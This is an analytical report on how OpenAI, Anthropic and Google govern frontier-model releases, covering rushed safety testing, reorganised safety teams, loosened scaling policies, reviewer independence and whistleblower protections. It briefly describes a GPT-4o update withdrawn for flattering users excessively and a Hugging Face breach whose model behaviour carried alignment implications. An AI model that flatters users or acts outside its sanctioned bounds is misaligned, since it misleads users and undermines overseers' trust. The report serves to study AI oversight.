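Murati noticed the discrepancy only because she asked Kwon herself. OpenAI's current rules are better on this point. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework covers a model, so an executive cannot settle the matter by citing the lawyers, though someone still has to bring the model to the group.

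OpenAI's directors were also poorly placed to notice a missed review. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. TBPN Digest reports that Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical expertise to judge the risks of GPT models, and that the board spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add.

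### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry to meet the launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The Post also reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

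OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had also held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. An anonymous member of the Preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing was "squeezed".

The team had tried to prepare by rehearsing the tests for a few weeks and lining up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the team member also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

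The fallback was a good idea because, after a bad result, OpenAI would have had to give up its newest version but not delay the launch. That makes it easier for testers to report bad news. However, the plan could only protect against dangers that somebody noticed in time, and the team had warned the SAG that it would have little time to analyse the results.

Both sides therefore agree that the review was rushed but disagree about whether it was good enough. Employees had expected the model to pass, and there is no sign that the SAG advised against the launch or was overruled.

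OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that such descriptions were not very fair and that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Automation can shorten some tests without making them worse, but it helps less with laboratory studies and tests that require experts to spend days with a model.

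### The teams OpenAI closed or reorganized

OpenAI has often changed the teams that work on the most serious risks, as the table shows.

| Date | Team or post | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, which studied how to build smarter-than-human AI safely | OpenAI disbanded the team; both its leaders left |
| July 2024 | Head of Preparedness | OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over |
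| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence | OpenAI disbanded the team and absorbed it into other departments; its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Early 2025 | Safety governance | OpenAI consolidated it under the SAG |
| March 2025 | Head of Preparedness | Candela stepped down to work on uses of AI in healthcare |
| July 2026 | Preparedness team | OpenAI divided responsibility by subject; it denies having disbanded the team |

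Closing Superalignment and AGI Readiness reduced the number of people whose main job was to think about dangers that current products do not yet pose. Neither team appears to have had the power to stop a release. Superalignment may have been weak even before it closed, since Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

Weeks after the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee makes recommendations about projects and cannot do the research that Superalignment did. Morris (2024) therefore overstates the similarity in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* by writing that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge".

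The changes in the Preparedness team matter more for release decisions, because the team prepared the evidence for the SAG under the first version of OpenAI's framework. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person at OpenAI with a safety job who had any real power. OpenAI did not announce his reassignment or Candela's departure at the time. A spokesperson said that Candela had worked closely on the new framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity.

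The SSC's staff members also changed quickly. The original committee included Mądry, the safety lead Lilian Weng, the alignment lead John Schulman, the head of security and the chief scientist. By April 2025, only the last two were still in similar roles at OpenAI.

New leaders may be as good as the old ones, but they have to learn what the company has promised and whether it has kept those promises. That can be hard even for people who have worked there for some time. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear who was working on what.

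Moving governance to the SAG may have made responsibility clearer. In April 2025, the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. The spokesperson said she was in effect leading all the governance work, including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI said the chair's one-year term was meant to balance continuity with new perspectives, but it also means the person who best understands past decisions may leave the post after a year.

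### When one team's work is split by subject

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company described the change as streamlining before its planned share sale. OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

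The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had become responsible for particular risks, and Constantin notes that OpenAI did not dispute this. OpenAI and the newspaper still disagree about whether these people form a team. The work was already spread out in April 2025, when OpenAI said that separate teams handled capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

Splitting safety work by subject can obscure the total risk. Suppose three specialists each estimate a 10% chance that Heron, the invented model, has crossed the threshold in their own area, and each considers that low enough to continue. If the three chances are independent, the chance that Heron has crossed at least one threshold is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 27%. Someone has to combine the estimates to see that figure, and it might lead to a different decision.

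Dangers can also combine. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and biology might help someone steal restricted research and then understand it, even if neither ability looks alarming alone. Other problems fit none of the categories. OpenAI first treated the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach as mainly a security matter, and so missed what it meant for alignment. A single team can make the same mistake, but it has more reason to look for problems that no one subject covers.

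The standard of proof may also become inconsistent. If the biology specialist adds safeguards whenever a danger "cannot be ruled out" and the cybersecurity specialist waits for a demonstrated attack, the same amount of doubt will lead to safeguards in biology but not in cybersecurity.

There are good arguments for the new arrangement. A biologist may do better work alongside the people who build the biological filters than in a general risk team. Specialists may also have more influence over colleagues they work with every day. Even if Constantin is right that "no single team now holds the whole picture", Jain or the SAG could still form an overall view. That depends largely on whether they have staff with the time to compare and combine the specialists' findings. OpenAI has not made clear whether they do.

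### Anthropic narrows a security standard

A company can also keep its safety body but change the rule the body applies. The body's advice will then change with the rule, so nobody has to reject it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a looser rule is not evidence that someone overruled the officer.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers model theft, eight days before first applying it. The standard had covered most risks from insiders. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, it covered only "basic" insider risk, meaning the risk from people without access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic applied the revised standard when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

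The standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to steal the model. Anthropic held that defending against more sophisticated insiders belonged to the next level, ASL-4, and said it would strengthen its protections as it prepared for that level. Few organisations can fully protect a valuable file from the people who need it for their work, so the narrower standard may have been more realistic.

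The timing is harder to defend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that lowering a requirement just before it applies defeats the purpose of having one. The change and the dates are public, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier standard by 22 May. If it would have, the change made little practical difference to the release. If not, the change let Anthropic launch a model it would otherwise have had to delay, without any reviewer having to back down.

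### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it removed its general promise to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy but did not mention a pause.

One reason was that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain findings made a weak case for action.

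Anthropic also gave political reasons, writing that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It still thought effective government action was achievable, but had come to see it as a long-term project.

The last reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited, for example, a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

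These reasons explain why Anthropic expected trouble with the old policy better than they justify dropping the promise to pause. Ambiguity need not prevent a company from acting, since Anthropic had already applied safeguards when it could not rule out a danger. And a promise to pause would matter precisely when the necessary safeguards are impossible. The policy itself contains a better argument for the change, which is that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the race to less careful ones. Whether that is convincing depends on how much the others would slow down, or what they would do with the lead.

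Anthropic made the change openly, before it reached the higher safety levels. It could have kept the policy looking strict by defining those levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. The change compares well with the one in May 2025, which came days before the standard applied.

But Anthropic also gave up an "internal forcing function" that it said had worked. The old policy was meant to make staff work faster on safeguards, because the company could not launch a model without them. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. It has now replaced some requirements that could hold up a launch with public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company grades its own progress on these goals, and missing one may embarrass it but not delay a launch.

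OpenAI also loosened its rules in April 2025, when it updated the Preparedness Framework and dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had specially trained to do better in dangerous areas such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, was happy overall with the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete. Without such tests, reviewers may underestimate what a determined user could get from a model, and the SAG could recommend a release it would have opposed with fuller evidence.

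### Missing safety reports at Google and OpenAI

In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Many people considered it the most capable model available. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that this broke voluntary commitments Google had made to the White House and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google regarded the release as experimental and published a report about three weeks later.

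In a similar case that April, OpenAI said it would not publish a separate system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Earlier, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that called it a frontier model.

A missing report does not prove that no review took place. Google's councils may have approved Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly, so these cases are weaker evidence of bypassing than Microsoft's test in India. They do show that a company can call a release "experimental", or decide that a model is not at the frontier, and so avoid publishing the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether its reviewers had done their work.

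### Has anyone overruled a formal recommendation?

None of these episodes includes a documented case of a chief executive rejecting a safety body's formal recommendation. The closest example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It said some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it went ahead because its other tests looked good and users who tried the update liked it.

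In that case, OpenAI released the model despite doubts from its testers. But the testers had described their impression of how the model behaved, and there is no sign that the SAG or any other formal body had advised against the release.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. OpenAI does not publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or count how often leadership rejects them, and Anthropic does not have to disclose a refusal by its Responsible Scaling Officer. Reviewers who expect to lose an argument may soften their advice before they put it in writing. An executive who can set the timetable, choose the reviewers or change the rule may rarely need to overrule anyone.

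## How independent are the people who decide?

Reviewers are more likely to soften their advice if their jobs or pay are in the chief executive's hands. Five questions help to reveal how dependent a reviewer is:

- Who appoints the person? An executive who chooses the reviewers can choose agreeable ones.
- Who can dismiss the person? A reviewer may start out free and still fear losing the post.
- To whom does the person report? A manager can influence a reviewer's priorities and decide whether bad news travels further.
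- What does the person own? Shares can make a delay expensive for the person who orders it.
- What other job does the person hold? A research chief who reviews safety has to judge the work of colleagues and subordinates.

The table applies these tests to two bodies and one officer inside the companies, and to Anthropic's outside trust. Anthropic last named Jared Kaplan as its RSO, so the entries on the RSO's shares and other job refer to him.

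| Test | RSO (Anthropic) | SAG (OpenAI) | SSC (OpenAI) | LTBT (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Not specified | The chief executive or a designee | Apparently the nonprofit's board | The existing trustees |
| Who can dismiss? | Not specified | The chief executive can decline to reappoint members after a year | Apparently the nonprofit's board | The other trustees can decline to re-elect a member after a year |
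| Reports to | Not specified; probably the chief executive | The chief executive | The nonprofit's board | Nobody in management |
| Owns | About 240 million shares | Not public | Personal holdings not public; the nonprofit owns 26% of the company | No financial interest |
| Other job | Chief science officer | Senior posts in the company | Mostly outside careers; some members may also be company directors | Outside careers |

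The LTBT does best on these tests and the SAG does worst. But the SAG sees the evidence on a model before the decision, while the LTBT's trustees normally receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. The trustees are therefore the least able to influence a decision in time, even though they are the most independent.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is partly independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano are both outside the company's board, which Christiano attends only as a non-voting observer (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the nonprofit's other directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even directors who own no shares oversee a charity that grows richer as OpenAI's value rises.

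The five tests miss one kind of dependence, the hope of a future job. Kahn reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the LTBT in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect affected his work as a trustee. A waiting period between the two jobs would make it easier for outsiders to be sure of that.

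### What Anthropic's founders own

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for the November listing, which makes each holding worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so each would keep about $4 billion at that price.

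If a delayed release lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper, including $200 million of the $4 billion they plan to keep. A founder with that much money may not care much about losing $200 million, but may care about having less to give away and about whether Anthropic stays ahead of its competitors.

Owning shares can also encourage caution, because a catastrophe could wipe out their value. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while the damage to everyone else could be far larger. A founder who considered only the value of their shares would therefore accept more risk than the public should.

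If Kaplan is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, both people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports are co-founders with similar financial stakes in the company, so neither has an obvious financial reason to be more cautious than the other.

### Who controls the trust?

The LTBT's trustees elect their successors, though Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". One of the five seats was vacant in October.

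Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the trust's board majority is four of seven seats, and that one of those four has extra approval requirements.

Anthropic's trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October the trust had three directors on the board and one seat vacant since May. The other three directors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. That rule may have changed, because Anthropic planned a new charter for the listing. The trust could, however, have secured its majority at any time by filling the seat.

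The founders control the remaining seats through a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's securities filing of 17 November, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's special share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

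The trust is difficult to change, but the trustees do not have final authority over changes. Under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust, and the required supermajority grew over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presented this power as a safeguard for investors. A critical forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could use it without the trustees' consent.

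Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This protects the trust better from outside investors than from insiders. Employees may care more about safety than investors do, but many also have much of their wealth in the company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff made it impossible for the directors to keep Sam Altman out.

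Outside shareholders who think Anthropic is ignoring the trust agreement will find it hard to enforce. Sharma notes that they must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them throughout the case. Few investors could meet these conditions at a company worth more than $1 trillion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement.

### What a stock market listing changes

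A stock market listing often makes directors more responsive to shareholders, who can vote them out. This is unlikely at Anthropic, because buyers of its ordinary shares together hold at most 49.9% of the general vote and have no say over the directors chosen by its trust. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, sets out the argument that those directors could put the public interest first and comfortably withstand a fall in the share price.

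The company can still come under financial pressure despite the protection against dismissal. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If delaying a model caused Anthropic to miss a target, the delay could cost much more than the lost sales. Staff also now see the value of their shares change every day, which may make a delay less popular with them.

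Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the promises to customers that the company would break. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it had $131 billion on hand, before the listing brought in more. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company can afford a pause of a few months much more easily than a long period of slower growth.

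Investors may also value caution. Anthropic sells largely to banks, insurers and drug companies, and Gadinis argues that these customers pay for trust and predictability. A serious accident could drive them away. This gives the company a commercial reason to prevent failures that its customers would notice, but less reason to prevent harms to other people.

The listing has made Anthropic easier to examine. In early October loops complained that the trust agreement was not public, and by the end of the month Anthropic had filed it with its prospectus. The filing showed that Anthropic uses an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported. Most listed companies must reserve that work for independent directors. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October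 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, and neither is an Anthropic executive.

### Why a second approver may add little

Requiring two people to approve a release helps only if one of them notices what the other misses. Suppose each approver has a probability p of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is p².

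Mistakes by colleagues are usually related. To allow for this, count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0 for each approver. The variance of that number is p(1−p). If r is the correlation between the two approvers' mistakes, their covariance is r·p(1−p), and the chance that both miss the flaw is:

p² + r·p(1−p)

The figures below are illustrative and assume that each approver misses one fatal flaw in five, so p = 0.2.

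| Correlation (r) | Chance that both miss the flaw | Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the two signers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the second signature prevents only half as many bad releases as it would if their mistakes were unrelated, and at a correlation of 1 it prevents none.

Choosing approvers who think differently can help as much as choosing more accurate ones. Suppose two approvers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The chance that both miss it is 12%. Lowering the correlation to 0.25 reduces that chance to 8%, while lowering each approver's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to about 8.6%.

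Shared interests can lead approvers to make the same mistakes, but shared evidence may matter more. If the report on Heron, the invented model, left out its higher test score, a chief executive, a safety officer and five trustees with no shares could all be misled by the omission, despite the trustees' financial independence.

OpenAI's SSC has some protection against this. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. That contact is most useful if directors can speak to specialists without an executive in the room, which OpenAI did not promise.

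### How outside raters grade governance

The Future of Life Institute is one of two nonprofits that have graded the companies on how they govern risk. For its AI Safety Index, it asks a panel of experts to give letter grades in six areas, based on public information and companies' answers to a survey. One area is governance and accountability, which includes a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 the panel gave Anthropic an A− in this area, OpenAI a C− and Google DeepMind a D.

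SaferAI, a French organisation, scores the companies' safety frameworks against good practice in identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risks. The overall scores that year were 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI and 20% for Google DeepMind.

Anthropic could get an A− from the Future of Life Institute and 35% from SaferAI because the two were judging different things. The institute gave credit for Anthropic's unusual legal structure, while SaferAI measured the company's written procedures against a demanding standard. SaferAI's low scores also reflect weaknesses in testing and safeguards, as well as governance.

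Both sets of grades are now old. OpenAI has since restructured and confirmed the SSC's power to halt releases, and Anthropic has replaced its framework and listed its shares. The grades are more useful for comparing the companies as they were then than for judging whether a particular reviewer could resist a chief executive today.

### The case for insiders

Outsiders need time to learn what insiders already know about the models. Gadinis writes that Anthropic drafts its own rules because it understands its technology better than any regulator. It could also understand that technology better than the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust do. Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in fields including AI safety, but the four serving in October came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not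 an AI safety body".

Insiders can also meet within the hour, and staff may more readily accept a delay from a colleague who understands their work. OpenAI's staff did not have that kind of trust in the company's directors in 2023. Anthropic makes a similar case for its founders, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the October filing, as KSL reported.

The founders' record is disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out grievances that include deals for $500 billion of computing power and the decision to drop the promise to pause. Amodei responded with a list of costly safety measures. He conceded that the company had handled some of the matters badly, but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. The founders have accepted some costs so far, but that does not show that they would accept a much larger one.

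Insiders' knowledge is a good reason to let them make the first judgement, but not to let them control all the evidence that others use to check it. Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangements, because companies often hide their failures. He points to scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the problems well before outsiders did.

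### Internal audit and separate lines of defence

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues that developers should employ a team that checks whether their risk management works and reports directly to the board. The auditors would have access to the company's systems but would not answer to the executives whose work they examined.

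The proposal draws on a model of corporate governance with three lines of defence:

- The teams that build and release models manage the risks of their own work.
- Risk and compliance specialists set standards for those teams and challenge their decisions.
- Internal auditors check the work of both groups and tell the board what they find.

In the three lines of defense model, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs mainly to the second line, the specialists who challenge decisions. But a chief science officer who also holds that post helps lead the research, so one person works in two lines that should be separate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar problem if its members lead the departments whose models it reviews. Neither company's main safety framework appears to assign the third line, independent assurance, to an internal audit team. Anthropic's yearly outside check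 of its procedures comes closest to filling that role.

An auditor could have caught the missing score in the Heron example. The auditor would pick a recent threshold decision, ask for every test run and compare the results with what the executives received, rather than read the finished report. This would give the board a second source of evidence, so it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as management.

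Audit would not replace the power to block a release, because auditors usually examine decisions after the fact. They are better at finding a faulty procedure than at stopping the next launch. Schuett also acknowledges that auditors slow work down, that management can capture them, and that they may lack the skill to recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in a field where even specialists disagree about what a test result means. A board committee could reduce the risk of capture by appointing the head of audit and setting the team's budget. If the chief executive did both, the auditors would be little more independent than the SAG.

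## How can staff report that a framework is being broken?

The evaluator who ran the test already knows that its score is missing from the Heron report, while an internal auditor would have to look for the omission. Whether the evaluator's knowledge helps depends on who receives their complaint and what they risk by making it.

### A complaint at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic had built Heron and reported the 66% score in its Risk Report but left out the 73%. The RSP requires a Risk Report to document the evaluations of each model it covers and their results, so the omission would plausibly break the policy.

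Staff can report a suspected breach by name or anonymously. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, Anthropic uses a commercial tool called NAVEX for anonymous complaints. Research partners and outside evaluators can apparently use the channel too. It covers only breaches of the RSP, and AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that were not yet public.

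Anthropic promises staff that they can report to either the RSO or an executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, such as telling the team to drop the score, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The RSP has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the same reports as the RSO. An executive who does not report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive, and would then be handling a complaint about their own boss. The director who hears complaints about the RSO does not have to be independent of management either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, so on the wording alone a complaint about the RSO could go to him, even though he approved the same report. Anthropic could close both gaps by sending these complaints to a named director whom the LTBT elected.

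Anthropic must investigate promptly, take corrective action if the complaint is justified, and document what it found. The RSP does not specify who investigates. The RSO's duties include handling such complaints, so the RSO might examine an omission from a report the RSO had signed.

The board gets an update on complaints every quarter, including those Anthropic found unjustified. This helps directors notice if managers keep dismissing complaints about the same thing. But the board hears sooner only if Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. If the evaluator complained just after one update and the investigators wrongly found no breach, the directors might not hear about Heron for three months. Anthropic may announce a serious breach publicly but does not have to, and the RSP does not require it to tell the LTBT.

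### Two routes at OpenAI

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), lets staff raise concerns with their manager or with the Compliance team, which also runs an anonymous Integrity Line. How OpenAI handles a complaint depends on whether it treats it as misconduct or as an AI safety concern.

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the complaint within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The person who complained normally gets an update within 30 days. OpenAI may also tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious enough.

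At OpenAI, Compliance reviews a safety concern without opening a formal investigation. It asks relevant experts whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, the matter can end there. Otherwise, Compliance can pass it to senior leaders, the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review, but Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when it is over.

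OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a breach of the framework could be treated as either. The evaluator's complaint should lead to an investigation if someone deliberately deleted Heron's higher score, but it might lead only to a review if a colleague forgot to include it. The evaluator may have no way of knowing which happened, and the decision-makers would be equally misled in either case.

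OpenAI's channel is broader than Anthropic's because staff can use it even when nobody has broken a rule, for instance if they think a safeguard is too weak. But Compliance mainly checks who made the decision and what they knew. The framework would allow the chief executive to reject the SAG's objections to a release after reading them, and Compliance could then correctly conclude that the right person had decided. The SSC would hear of the dispute through this channel only if Compliance chose to pass it on.

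### Google, and the missing numbers

Google DeepMind does not appear to publish a procedure for reporting breaches of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against staff who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. DeepMind staff could rely on that protection, but they would not learn from the code whether to take a complaint about a threshold decision to the safety councils, the lawyers or the Launch Review forum.

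None of the three companies appears to disclose how many complaints it has received about its framework, or how many it found to be justified. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff have seen no breaches or are afraid to report them. Publishing a yearly count of complaints, with a line on each outcome, would help and need not identify anyone. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures every year from 2027, but only on reports that reach the state.

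### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024. A month later, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI said it would release past employees from the agreements. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), press coverage made the company back down, and the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

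In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these cover illegal activity, and no law yet regulated many of the risks they feared. AI News lists what they asked of the companies:

- not to enforce non-disparagement terms, or retaliate against staff for criticism about risk
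- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- to support open criticism, with protection for trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The following month, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements illegally restricted staff, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

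The companies have since met some of these demands. Anthropic promises in the RSP that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, or from disclosing that the clause exists. Both companies have anonymous channels, but the reports go to people inside the company, not to independent experts.

The last demand has made the least progress. When OpenAI (2026) published its policy in January, it cited national security and said that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Meeting this demand carries a risk, because an employee who wrongly decides that the internal process has failed could give away information that helps a rival or an attacker. But without some such protection, an employee whose complaint has produced no result can safely take the confidential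 details only to the authorities. Jacob Hilton, another signer, credited OpenAI with changing its non-disparagement terms but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

### What the law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce. AIWI points out that most US technology companies can dismiss staff at will, and that internal policies don't usually create legal rights. It also cites Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that raising a concern internally may increase the risk, as AIWI suggests, because most people probably complain internally first. If 95% of people who raised concerns did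 so internally and they accounted for 90% of the retaliation cases, those who went outside would face retaliation about twice as often.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and they can enforce their rights in court. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another protected employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

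Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the complaints and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the complaint. Unlike Anthropic's special rule for the RSO, this exception covers a chief executive.

In court, an employee must show that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee,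 which she denies. SB 53 probably did not cover her concerns, since they did not involve a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also binds OpenAI to its Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from the better-known Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic likewise addresses the law in a document separate from its RSP. An employee who reports a breach of the Preparedness Framework or the RSP may therefore have to show that the same conduct violated the document covered by the law, misled the public about catastrophic risk, or created a specific and substantial danger. The Heron evaluator could argue that the published report was misleading, but someone who noticed only that a required internal review had not taken place might have a weaker case.

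European law protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, this applies if the company or the authorities failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. These conditions come close to the signers' last demand in 2024. But many of the companies' researchers work in California, where EU law is unlikely to protect them.

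In the United States, federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal in August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. Unlike SB 53, it is not limited to catastrophic risks, so it would cover more of the dangers that the 2024 signers had in mind.

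### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

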